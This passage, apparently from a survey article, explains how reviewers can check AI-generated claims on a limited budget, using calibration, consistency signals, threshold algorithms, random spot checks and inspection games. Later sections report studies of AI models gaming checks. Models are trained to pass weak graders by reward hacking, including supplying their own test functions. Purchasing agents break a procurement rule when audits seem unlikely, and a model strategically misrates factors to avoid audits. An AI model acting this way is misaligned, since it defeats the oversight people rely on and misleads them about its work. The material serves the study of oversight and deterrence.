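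The rule never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews mentioned it. A rule based on past scores gives little weight to an aspect that almost never affects them, even if the rare exceptions are serious. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always judge such aspects. For ethics, this added one judgement per paper and left accuracy almost unchanged. The hospital might likewise check its supplier's licence every time, wherever it ranks.

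### Several agents and one person to ask

People who supervise several agents have to decide whose question to answer first. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search for it in old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

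They prove that no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. Suppose three agents are stuck:

- Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records.
- Task B costs 1 per period, and its agent has a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer.

| Tasks waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
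|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should start with A, which is the most urgent. If C is also waiting, the person should start with B, even though nothing about A or B has changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C.

The value of the person's time depends on which other tasks are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang estimate it by solving the problem exactly for each pair of tasks and calculating how much the two delay each other by sharing one person. If the person is available half the time and two stuck tasks lose 4 and 1 per period, the task losing 1 waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2. Adding up these losses gives a policy whose total loss was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible in 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks.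 Its loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simpler rules, such as always asking. Compared with a similar policy that ignored the sharing, its loss was 2.3% lower with four tasks and 12.1% lower with 48.

They also tried the policy with real language models choosing suppliers, four purchases at a time. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy that ignored sharing never searched, because a search wasn't worth its cost to any single agent. The policy with prices made 3.6 searches per set and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0, since each successful search also freed the person for another agent. It cost 11.2% less on average, but the saving varied so much across the ten sets that the figure is very uncertain. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

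Asking a person fewer questions doesn't always make better use of their time. Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can carry on while it waits. In one of their examples, under the optimal policy, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given an extra piece of work.

In the model, the person's answers are always correct, however many questions they have already answered. If people who answer agents' questions tire as Anthropic's testers seemed to, each question does harm beyond the delay it causes, because it makes later answers less reliable.

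## How can suspect claims be found?

To decide whether a check is worth doing, a reviewer needs to know how likely each claim is to be wrong. The hospital example used assumed probabilities, but in practice the reviewer has to estimate them from warning signals, which are weak checks that can run on every claim. Common signals are the model's stated confidence, disagreement between repeated answers, a score from a separate model, and comparison with the sources.

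### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to get is the model's own stated confidence, such as "95% sure". A reviewer can use these numbers to decide which claims to check first as long as wrong claims get lower numbers than right ones. Using them to accept claims without a strong check also requires calibration, which means, for example, that nine in ten of the claims marked "90% sure" are right. A model can rank its claims fairly well and still be badly calibrated.

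In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ChatGPT on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate of its chance of solving a conjecture was 62%, but it solved only about 10%. Its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures it solved, so they could help someone decide which of its proofs to read first, even though they overstated its success rate about sixfold.

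Unsolved research problems are an extreme case. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random. Two models did better than the human tester.

Models that reason before they answer seem to be better at matching their confidence to their accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, since a model whose confidence was always 20 points too high would have a perfect correlation. The models' confidence also varied too little with question difficulty. The non-reasoning models' stated confidence was a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases,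 which makes claims harder to rank. If 30 of the hospital's 40 claims are rated 95%, the reviewer can't tell from the ratings which of the 30 to check first.

Two models can state the same confidence but differ in how often they are right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time.

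Sánchez's results also suggest that claims requiring more linked look-ups are more likely to be wrong, a warning sign that doesn't involve asking the model anything. Six models answered questions from a folder of invented financial documents, with irrelevant files mixed in. They got 92% to 100% right when a question needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% when it needed five. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, and Sánchez warns that some of the paper's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader worked. Still, it seems reasonable to be more suspicious of a claim that combines five documents than of one copied from a single table.

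Training can make a model's stated confidence more useful. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes rewarding a model for justified confidence and penalising it for confident errors. After this training, the model expressed uncertainty when it was wrong instead of confidence, so its errors became easier to find.

### Errors that repeat

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give a date only if it knew the answer. It gave a different date on each of three attempts ("03-07", "15-06" and "01-01"), which is a clear sign of guessing, and all three were wrong.

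Disagreement between a model's repeated answers can't expose an error that the model makes every time. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models factual questions, three times each. When they asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, the answer was baseball all three times, but the correct answer is football. The researchers call an error a "ghost" if at least two of the three answers agree, and "flickering" if all three differ.

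In three of the four models, ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the errors, depending on the set of questions. In the fourth they made up 16% to 30%. Given one flickering error and one correct answer, disagreement would pick out the error 80% to 96% of the time. Given a ghost instead, it would do so 34% to 55% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. Darshan and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly circular, because they used agreement to define the two groups. Ghosts were still harder to detect with measures that didn't reuse the definition, though the gap was smaller.

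Running the model more times won't help much with these errors, because a model that has learned a false fact will probably still repeat it on the hundredth attempt. Darshan and colleagues report internal confidence for only one model, and it didn't help there either. On trivia questions, it averaged 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. If the hospital's AI system misreads the supplier's licence the same way on every run, its answers will agree, and a reviewer who takes agreement as proof will accept the error.

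Asking a different model may help expose errors that the first model repeats consistently. LLaDA and Dream both got the same 347 questions wrong. On 248 of these, LLaDA's error was consistent when the question was repeated, but Dream's answers varied on 181 of those 248. That is encouraging, although Dream's errors varied more in general. On the other 67, both models' errors were consistent, so repeating the question to either one would have raised little suspicion.

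Whether an error persists when the prompt changes depends partly on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors persisted on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while far more of the errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, looked like random guesses. Disagreement between a model's answers is therefore probably better at catching errors about facts the model never learned than falsehoods that many people repeat.

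### A second model, or the sources

A separate model can score each claim, but it may be too generous or share the first model's mistakes. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) reports a test on maths problems in which two small verifier models gave wrong answers an average score of 0.83 to 0.84 out of 1. A reviewer who accepted everything above 0.8 would have accepted a typical wrong answer.

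Comparing a claim with its source brings in evidence from outside the model. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that this depends on retrieving outside knowledge, so it can fail if the search returns the wrong documents. The model doing the comparison also makes mistakes. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) includes a manual analysis of 150 inconsistencies that each checker model had missed. Some were true details that didn't appear in the source, and the checkers may have missed them because they had learned the facts in training. The checkers also wrongly flagged facts that the source stated explicitly.

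Accurate figures can make a false explanation look trustworthy. Sánchez describes a real case in which an AI agent mixed invented claims with accurate tables. A reviewer who checked only the tables would have found nothing wrong. Sánchez recommends tracing every statement to a source file instead of scoring the answer as a whole.

### Accept, reject or check

Kiyani and colleagues prove that if each claim has a calibrated score, the best review policy needs only two thresholds. The reviewer accepts claims that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and runs a strong check on those in between.

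Their formula for the best achievable cost explains why. If W is a claim's score and a strong check costs 1, then

lowest average cost = average of min{1, a(1 − W), bW}.

Here a is the loss from accepting a wrong claim and b is the loss from rejecting a right one, where running one strong check counts as a loss of 1. A claim with score W has a 1 − W chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is a(1 − W) for accepting it and bW for rejecting it. For each claim, the best policy is to accept, reject or run a strong check, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Kiyani and colleagues get a by dividing the penalty they put on the miss rate by the share of claims that are wrong. They get b by dividing the penalty they put on the false rejection rate by the share that are right.

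By the formula, rejecting a claim has a lower expected loss than checking it when W is below 1/b, and accepting it does when W is above 1 − 1/a. If accepting a wrong claim is as bad as having to do 10 strong checks (a = 10) and rejecting a right one is as bad as having to do 4 (b = 4), the reviewer should reject claims with W below 0.25, accept those above 0.9 and check everything between.

For a load-bearing claim, a is larger. If accepting it wrongly would cost as much as 100 checks, the upper threshold rises to 0.99.

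Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are right and a weak check gives every claim 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, but accepting a claim would cost 2 on average and rejecting it 3.2, so the reviewer should use a strong check on all 100. The score also needs sharpness, which means that it is often close to 0 or 1. Here is a sharper weak check on 100 claims, of which 80 are again right:

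| Score | Number of claims | Best action | Average cost per claim | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 75 | Accept | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 15 | Strong check | 1 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 10 | Reject | 0.2 | 2 |

The total falls from 100 to 32, and the reviewer makes only 15 strong checks. But this depends on the scores being calibrated. If the claims scored 0.98 were right only 85% of the time, accepting those 75 would add 112.5 to the total instead of 15, which is more than strong checks on all of them would add.

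### Adjusting the thresholds along the way

Since real scores are often badly calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that doesn't need calibration. The user sets two targets, such as accepting at most 10% of the wrong claims and rejecting at most 10% of the right ones. The algorithm then handles the claims one at a time:

1. It gets a score from the weak check.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, it runs a strong check.
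3. If the score is outside them, it usually accepts or rejects the claim, but with a small probability it runs a strong check anyway.
4. After any strong check, it follows the result and adjusts the thresholds.

The random checks in step 3 are necessary because the algorithm gets no feedback on claims it accepts based on their score. Without them, if the weak check started giving nearly everything a high score, the algorithm would accept nearly everything and have no way to detect its mistakes.

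These random checks cover only a small share of the high-scoring claims, so the algorithm has to give each of them more weight. It does this by dividing each adjustment by q, the probability of checking a claim with that score. When a strong check finds a wrong claim, the upper threshold moves

- up by step × (1 − target) ÷ q, if the claim scored above it
- down by step × target ÷ q, if it did not.

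Suppose the target is 10%, the step is 0.01, and the algorithm checks one in ten of the claims above the threshold and all of those in the middle. Of 100 wrong claims, 10 score above the threshold and 90 are in the middle. On average, the algorithm checks one of the 10, which raises the threshold by 0.09. It also checks all 90 in the middle, and each lowers the threshold by 0.001, for a total of 0.09. The changes cancel out, so the threshold stays where 10% of the wrong claims score above it. If the algorithm didn't divide by q (here 0.1), the one random check would raise the threshold by only 0.009, so the threshold would drift down and more errors would get through.

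The lower threshold works the same way, using right claims that the algorithm might reject.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay near their targets, no matter what the claims are or how poor the weak check is. But the guarantee is loose when there are few claims. With the settings above and 95% confidence, their formula allows a miss rate of up to 53% after 1,000 wrong claims and up to 13% after 100,000. This makes the guarantee useful for a company that handles a huge stream of claims, but not for a hospital with a single report that contains two errors.

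In the experiments, the error rates settled close to the targets. One task was solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, another model scored each proposal, and the strong check was a program that compared a digit with the solution.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
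| Algorithm, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest of three sets of maths problems, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem. Checking every answer gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 strong checks per problem.

Sharpness seems to explain the difference between easy and hard maths. On the easiest problems, the weak scores were on average 0.47 away from 0.5, close to the maximum. On the hardest they were only 0.36 away, and the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped much more. The weak check was therefore least useful on the hardest problems, where the model made the most errors, getting about half wrong on its own.

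### When checking more does worse

Many systems have a model review its own answer and correct it if necessary. This check is weak, and it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared re-checking every answer with re-checking only those that seemed likely to benefit, in *Think Again or Think Longer?*. They told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to run at least two checks on its answer and change it only if the checks failed. Another small model, trained on past attempts, chose which answers to re-check.

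| Test | First answer | Re-check all | Re-check some | Longer first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.4% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 59.0% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76.5% | 72.3% | not tested | not tested |

On GSM8K, re-checking only 3% of the answers beat re-checking all of them, mostly because some answers had been cut off. Of the 1,319 first answers, 38 had hit the length limit, and only six of those were right. Re-checking raised that to 20. Re-checking the other 1,281 overturned enough right answers to lose about 14, which cancelled out the gain. The selective policy avoided this loss by leaving most of those answers alone.

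Dip and colleagues also tried doubling the first answer's length limit without re-checking. On both maths tests, this was about as accurate as selective re-checking and used less computing (28% less on MATH500). They recommend tuning the first answer's length limit before adding re-checking.

The selection method was therefore good at spotting unfinished answers, which is much easier than spotting bad reasoning. A simple formula that used features such as the answer's length and completeness did nearly as well as the trained model. Dip and colleagues say their results don't establish a general detector of reasoning errors. They also found cases in which checking didn't help because the model made the same mistake again.

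On CommonsenseQA, re-checking every answer changed about 6% of them from right to wrong. Taking a majority vote over five separate answers raised accuracy to 78.4%, but used about five times as much computing as a single answer.

### The same score can mean different things

A score can be calibrated overall and still mislead about particular kinds of claim. Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.9 to each of 40 claims, 20 about prices and 20 forecasts. All the price claims are right, but only 16 of the forecasts are. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, since 36 of the 40 claims, or 90%, are right. But a reviewer who accepts everything above 0.85 and saves strong checks for the rest will accept all four wrong forecasts.

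*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* found a similar problem within a set of coding tasks. It sorted the tasks into four groups by the effort needed to check them, and ranked individual tasks by a suspicion score divided by that effort. With the model Qwen3-8B, 71% of answers were wrong in the highest-effort group, compared with 42% in the lowest. But a policy with one threshold for all four groups checked only 15% of the highest-effort group and 31% of the lowest. In the highest-effort group, the suspicion score had no statistically significant link to whether an answer was wrong.

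Giving each group its own threshold helped on the coding tasks. With 20% of the resources needed to check everything, the share of checks that found an error rose from 61% to 66% with one model and from 69% to 84% with LLaMA3-8B. But with Qwen3-8B on maths problems, the share fell from 38% to 31%. Separate thresholds make each group use its own share of the checks, which wastes effort if checking by the single ranking was already finding the errors.

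The paper therefore recommends testing separate thresholds before adopting them. Its method first tries both policies on a sample with known results. It uses separate thresholds only if they do no worse on that sample and the groups really differ, both in how informative the score is and in how often answers are wrong. This kept most of the gain on coding and avoided the loss on maths. For the hospital, it would mean collecting checked claims from earlier reports and comparing the errors among price claims and forecasts with the same score.

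### Which weak check, and how strict?

Hajihashemi and Shen extend Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm to choose between several weak checks, each with its own pair of thresholds. The new algorithm picks a weak check at random for each answer, but gradually becomes more likely to pick those that have predicted the strong check's results well for the resources they use. It also combines the weak check's score with how many other answers to the same question agree with the one being checked.

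The new algorithm was tested with two small verifier models, one costing twice as much as the other, on alternating blocks of easy and hard questions. On maths problems, it chose the cheaper verifier for 55% of easy questions and 19% of hard ones. With a target miss rate of 20%, it missed 16% of the wrong answers, while the original algorithm missed 77% with the cheaper verifier and 58% with the other. The new algorithm also cost less overall. But the original had no access to the agreement signal, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing between verifiers. The test also used only 400 maths problems, too few for the original guarantee to mean much.

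Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how high a score must be before a company can release an answer without human review. In their case study, one model answers questions about financial reports, and a stronger model scores each answer and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. The company wants at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. This measure differs from Kiyani and colleagues' miss rate.

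An answer can score highly several times in a row and still be wrong. When Cho and Sun required three consecutive scores of at least 0.90, the system released 87% of the answers, but 8.2% of those were wrong. Requiring five scores of at least 0.95 lowered the error rate to 5.7%, which is close enough to the error limit that the difference could be chance. Requiring three perfect scores eliminated almost all errors, but the system then released only 1.3% of the answers.

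In their own method, experts evaluate a sample of the answers that each possible rule would release. A rule passes only if a statistical test gives good evidence that its error rate is below 5%, and the company uses the passing rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, people handle everything.

With 1,000 evaluations, the method usually released no answers, and on average it released 2.5% of them. With 5,000, it released 24%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. The evaluations came from a corrected answer key, so nobody has yet shown that evaluations by busy experts would work as well. If evaluating an answer takes as long as handling a question from scratch, the company would need to process about 20,700 more questions before it saved any time.

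Cho and Sun prove that, for any method, the number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the error rate and the limit, so halving the margin quadruples the number. In their simulations, it rose from 600 with a margin of five percentage points to 16,300 with a margin of one. Running the AI more often doesn't help, because that shows how often answers pass the verifier but not how often the passing answers are right.

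### How much can cheap screening help?

You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, proves a limit on what a weak check can do for a reviewer with a small budget. Suppose the reviewer screens K claims with a weak check and uses strong checks on B of them. If p is the base rate of wrong claims, the share of strong checks that find one can be at most

p + √(0.35 × J × K ÷ B).

J measures, in bits, how much the weak score reveals about whether a claim is wrong. It is zero for a useless score and would be about 0.29 for a perfect score at the hospital, where 5% of the claims are wrong.

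The hospital has K = 40 and B = 5. Suppose its weak check has a J of only 0.01. Each random check would have a 5% chance of finding an error, so five would find 0.25 errors on average. Using the weak check to choose what to review could raise that chance to at most 22%, or about 1.1 errors in five checks. Even a poor signal could therefore help the reviewer find about four times as many errors in the same time, although this is an upper limit and the actual gain may be smaller.

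The improvement over random checking grows at most with the square root of the number of claims screened, so screening four times as many claims can at most double it. A proof by You shows that the simple policy of checking the claims with the highest suspicion scores can achieve square-root growth when the signal is weak and the reviewer checks a fixed share of the claims.

When the reviewer can check only a tiny share of claims, the gain depends on how extreme the highest scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, screening 10,000 claims per strong check instead of 100 increases the gain by less than 50%. If the scores have a heavy tail, meaning very high scores are rare but not vanishingly so, the gain can triple. A weak check that occasionally finds a flat contradiction between a claim and its source might produce heavy-tailed scores.

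You's model assumes that the claims are independent and that nobody is trying to fool the weak check. It also measures the signal's quality as an average over all errors. A signal can do well on average and still miss one type of error, and screening more claims with it won't move those errors up the ranking. If the hospital ranks its claims by how much repeated answers disagree, a licence that the AI system misreads the same way every time will stay near the bottom of the list.

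## What does a random spot check show?

Picking claims at random gives every claim the same chance of being checked, including those that raise no suspicion. Checking five of 40 claims gives each a one in eight chance.

Suppose the reviewer draws five claims at random and all five are right. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give a formula for how far to trust the whole report after that. They call a report reliable if none of its claims is false, and they assume that a reliable report always passes. The chance that a report is reliable, given that it passed, is then

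trust after a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q),

where p is the chance that the report is reliable before anyone checks it, and q is the chance that an unreliable report passes.

If the hospital's report is unreliable, two of its 40 claims are false. The first claim the reviewer draws then has a 38/40 chance of being true, the next has a 37/39 chance, and so on. Multiplying the five chances gives q = 76%, the chance that an unreliable report passes. Suppose also that the report is as likely to be reliable as not. Out of 1,000 such reports, all 500 reliable ones pass, and so do 381 of the unreliable ones. Passing the five checks therefore raises the reviewer's trust in the report from 50% to 500/881, or 57%.

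Whether 57% is enough depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a report makes sense only if trust is at least L ÷ (V + L), where V is the gain from accepting a reliable report and L is the loss from accepting an unreliable one. If the hospital would gain $20,000 or lose $30,000, it needs at least 60% trust, so this pass isn't enough to justify switching supplier.

Starting from even odds is also generous. If errors are independent, the hospital's 5% base rate would leave only 13% of reports error-free. If each unreliable report still has two errors, passing the spot check would raise the chance that a report is reliable from 13% to only 16%.

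### Checking only the load-bearing claims

The reviewer could instead draw the five claims from the ten that the recommendation rests on. If both errors are among those ten, an unreliable report passes 22% of the time, and a pass raises trust from 50% to 82%, above the 60% the hospital needs.

The 82% figure holds only if the reviewer knows where the errors would be. The reviewer checks none of the other 30 claims, so if both errors were there, the report would pass every time. If the errors were equally likely to be anywhere in the report, five checks among the load-bearing claims would miss both 76% of the time, as often as five checks across all 40.

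There is still a good reason to check only the ten load-bearing claims, since the hospital mainly needs to know whether those are right. If errors are equally likely anywhere in the report, the chance that all ten are right is 78% before any checks. It rises to 81% if five claims drawn from the whole report pass, and to 88% if five drawn from the ten pass. By checking only load-bearing claims, the reviewer learns more about the decision but almost nothing about the background claims, which matters if someone later relies on one.

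### Longer reports make a pass less informative

Adding true claims to a report makes its false claims harder to find with a fixed number of checks. Bańka and Chudziak showed this using FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims that people had already labelled as supported or not. The evidence in FEVEROUS is in text and tables, while in FEVER it is only in text. They assembled the claims into artificial documents, half of them unreliable, and simulated random checks on each.

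On FEVEROUS, with two false claims in each unreliable document and five claims checked per document, 22% of unreliable documents passed when they had 10 claims, and 88% passed when they had 80. The share of all documents that passed rose from 61% to 94%, while the share of passing documents that were reliable fell from 82% to 53%. A manager who looked only at the pass rate would think quality had improved. The results on FEVER were nearly identical.

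The tests used the labels as the checks, so each test simulated the same draw that the formula describes. The agreement therefore confirms that the mathematics is right, but not that real AI-written reports behave this way.

The formula also gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen level of trust. Bańka and Chudziak work this out for 10 and 80 claims, again with two errors and even starting odds, and the same calculation gives the figures for 40:

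| Claims in the report | Checks for 80% trust | Checks for 90% trust |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |

The number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to the report's length. The hospital would need 20 checks to reach 80%, four times its budget.

The effect is much weaker if longer reports also contain more errors. When one claim in five was false regardless of length, trust after a pass fell only from 82% for reports with 10 claims to 76% for reports with 80. So a reviewer learns least from a pass when the report is long and has very few errors, which is the kind of report better AI systems are likely to produce.

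Bańka and Chudziak recommend either checking more claims as the number of claims grows or limiting the length of the output. Restricting the checks to load-bearing claims also helps. If the AI system added 40 true sentences about the supplier's history, the reviewer would still draw five claims from the same ten.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that checking a false claim always exposes it. If a check exposed a false claim only 80% of the time, trust after five clean checks among the ten load-bearing claims would be 75% instead of 82%.

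It also treats all false claims as equally bad, so a wrong founding year makes a report just as unreliable as a wrong licence.

Errors may also come in clusters, for example because the AI system misread one brochure and drew eight claims from it. An unreliable report with eight false claims out of 40 is easier to catch. Only 31% of such reports would pass five random checks, and a report that passed would have a 77% chance of being reliable. But a reviewer who picked five claims from a different source would miss the whole cluster.

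Random checks show more about an AI system than about any one of its reports. Five clean checks on one report still allow an error rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). If the hospital made five random checks on each of 60 reports and found no errors, it could conclude that the system's error rate was below 1%, as long as the system and the kind of report had stayed the same. Random checks can also show when the thresholds of a weak check need adjusting, or what a continuous monitor has missed.

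### When the author can guess which claims get checked

So far, where the errors are hasn't depended on which claims the reviewer checks. It may if the report's writer gains from unnoticed errors. Suppose the new supplier writes the hospital's report itself and knows that the reviewer always checks prices and licences. It can then tell the truth about those and exaggerate its delivery record.

Mathematicians call this an inspection game. One side might gain from breaking an obligation, and the other has too few inspections to check everything. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, trace the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and survey its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

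Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector is predictable, the other side cheats where there will be no inspection. If the other side never cheats, the inspector has no reason to inspect, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. The solution is for both to act at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in two weeks. A cheater gains 1 if nobody notices and loses 1 if caught. If the inspection always happens in the first week, the cheater waits until the second and gains 1. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) derives the best probabilities for games like this. Here, the inspector should inspect in the first week with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the second. Someone who cheats in the first week then gains 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 1 with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3. Someone who waits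 gains 1 if the inspection has already been used and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1/3. Randomizing the timing therefore cuts the cheater's average gain from 1 to 1/3 without any extra inspections.

Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit to the random schedule in advance, the other side will comply while any inspections remain and cheat once it has seen the last one. The hospital should therefore not let the supplier see its checking budget run out. It could give each claim a separate one-in-eight chance of being checked, so that another check is always possible.

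Real inspections can fail because they aren't random enough. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. According to a simple model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the fines should have covered the cost. One reason Avenhaus gives for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before any tickets were checked.

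Asking an AI model which claims to check could create the same weakness. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then rate how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. A checker can test a rating by changing that part of the input a few times and seeing how often the answer changes. A few tries give a noisy result, so even a truthful rating usually loses some points. If the checker mainly tests the parts the model rated as important, the model can avoid losing points by rating more parts as unimportant.

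A simulated agent that maximised its score under this rule rated 37% of the factors at zero when it should have reported their true influence. When Zhang and colleagues reserved 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the ratings, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. Real language models behaved the same way when they saw a table of the payoff for each option. They followed the incentive much less when they had only a description of the checking rule, so current models may not exploit such a rule unless someone explains the benefit.

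The precaution uses few resources anyway. If the hospital asks its AI system to list the load-bearing claims, it can reserve a tenth of its checks for claims picked at random from the whole report. With five checks per report, that is one random check every two reports.

### How much checking deters cheating?

Being unpredictable isn't enough if cheaters have little to lose. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain:

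chance of detection × penalty > (1 − chance of detection) × gain.

Rearranging this gives the condition that Avenhaus derives for arms control:

chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

The gain is what the cheater gets if nobody notices. The penalty is how much worse off a caught cheater is than someone who complied.

Suppose the supplier gains $1,000 from each false claim the hospital believes and must pay $4,000 under its contract for each one the hospital catches. False claims lose the supplier money on average only if the chance of detection is above 20%. If a check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, the hospital must check more than 25% of the claims, or more than ten out of 40. With only five checks, the chance of detection is 10%, and the penalty would have to be more than $9,000.

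The rate can differ from claim to claim. Avenhaus notes that inspectors need to look hardest where violations are most profitable. If a false background claim gained the supplier only $100, about a 3% chance of a check would be enough to deter it. The hospital could then check each of the ten load-bearing claims with 25% probability and each of the other 30 with 3% probability, an average of about three and a half checks. This fits its budget and deters the supplier from falsifying any of the claims.

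### Penalties during training

An AI model has no money, so it can't be fined. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes two substitutes. While a model is learning, the penalty can be a lower reward. For language-model agents, it can be a rejected output or restricted access to other agents.

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A low score for a caught cheat changes the model directly, so the model doesn't have to understand or fear the penalty. The scoring program is often a weak check, such as a few software tests, and the model can learn to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

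Spot checks can prevent reward hacking. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. A weak check looked only at the last two digits of each answer, and the prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the weak check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

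They prove that the correction reduces errors only if it is stronger than the pull towards errors from the weak check's rewards, which resembles the deterrence condition. They also prove that nobody can reliably tell which accepted answers are wrong from the weak check's results alone, however many there are, so some information has to come from a stronger check.

In another experiment, random audits failed to reduce cheating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on programming problems. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the grader then ran. Passing answers scored 3.5 and failing answers scored 0.5. They audited about a third of the passing answers at random and changed the score of each cheat they caught to −2.5. By the end of training, 46% to 56% of the answers were cheats, about the same as with no audits (53%).

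The deterrence formula would have predicted this. Compared with failing honestly, cheating gained 3 points if it went unnoticed and lost 3 if caught, so the chance of detection had to be above 50% to deter cheating.

Li and colleagues solved this by starting their audits with the problems where the fewest answers passed. Their training method scores each answer relative to 15 others for the same problem, so an undetected cheat is rewarded most when few of the others pass. Cheating fell to almost nothing within about ten training steps, with about half as many audits as the random method used. This worked when they audited 20% of the passing answers but not when they audited 10%. It was also important to score caught cheats below honest failures. When both scored 0.5, the same way of choosing audits left 46% of answers as cheats.

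Random audits can work if the penalty is large enough. On an arithmetic puzzle, Li and colleagues audited 28% of passing answers at random and scored caught cheats at −5.94, compared with 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for a failure. By the formula, any chance of detection above 14% should have been enough to deter cheating, and cheating did fall below 1%. But these models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with the targeted audits. Li and colleagues attribute most of the losses of this kind to the randomness of the corrections and to how the audits were spread.

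However, the formula is only a rough guide to training. On the programming problems, caught cheats scored −11.5, so a 20% chance of detection should have been enough to deter cheating. Li and colleagues audited 40% of passing answers, but cheating persisted or came back in three of four runs. The training method in that set-up rescales scores within each group, which limits the effect of one very low score.

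### Penalties for models already in use

After training, a penalty can influence a model only through text in its input, such as a statement that audits happen or that another agent was penalized.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve models, most of them open models that companies can run themselves. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Its instructions included a state rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

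When the instructions gave the rule without mentioning a penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven models complied less often. With at most 25 trials per setting, some of the drops were small enough to be noise, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

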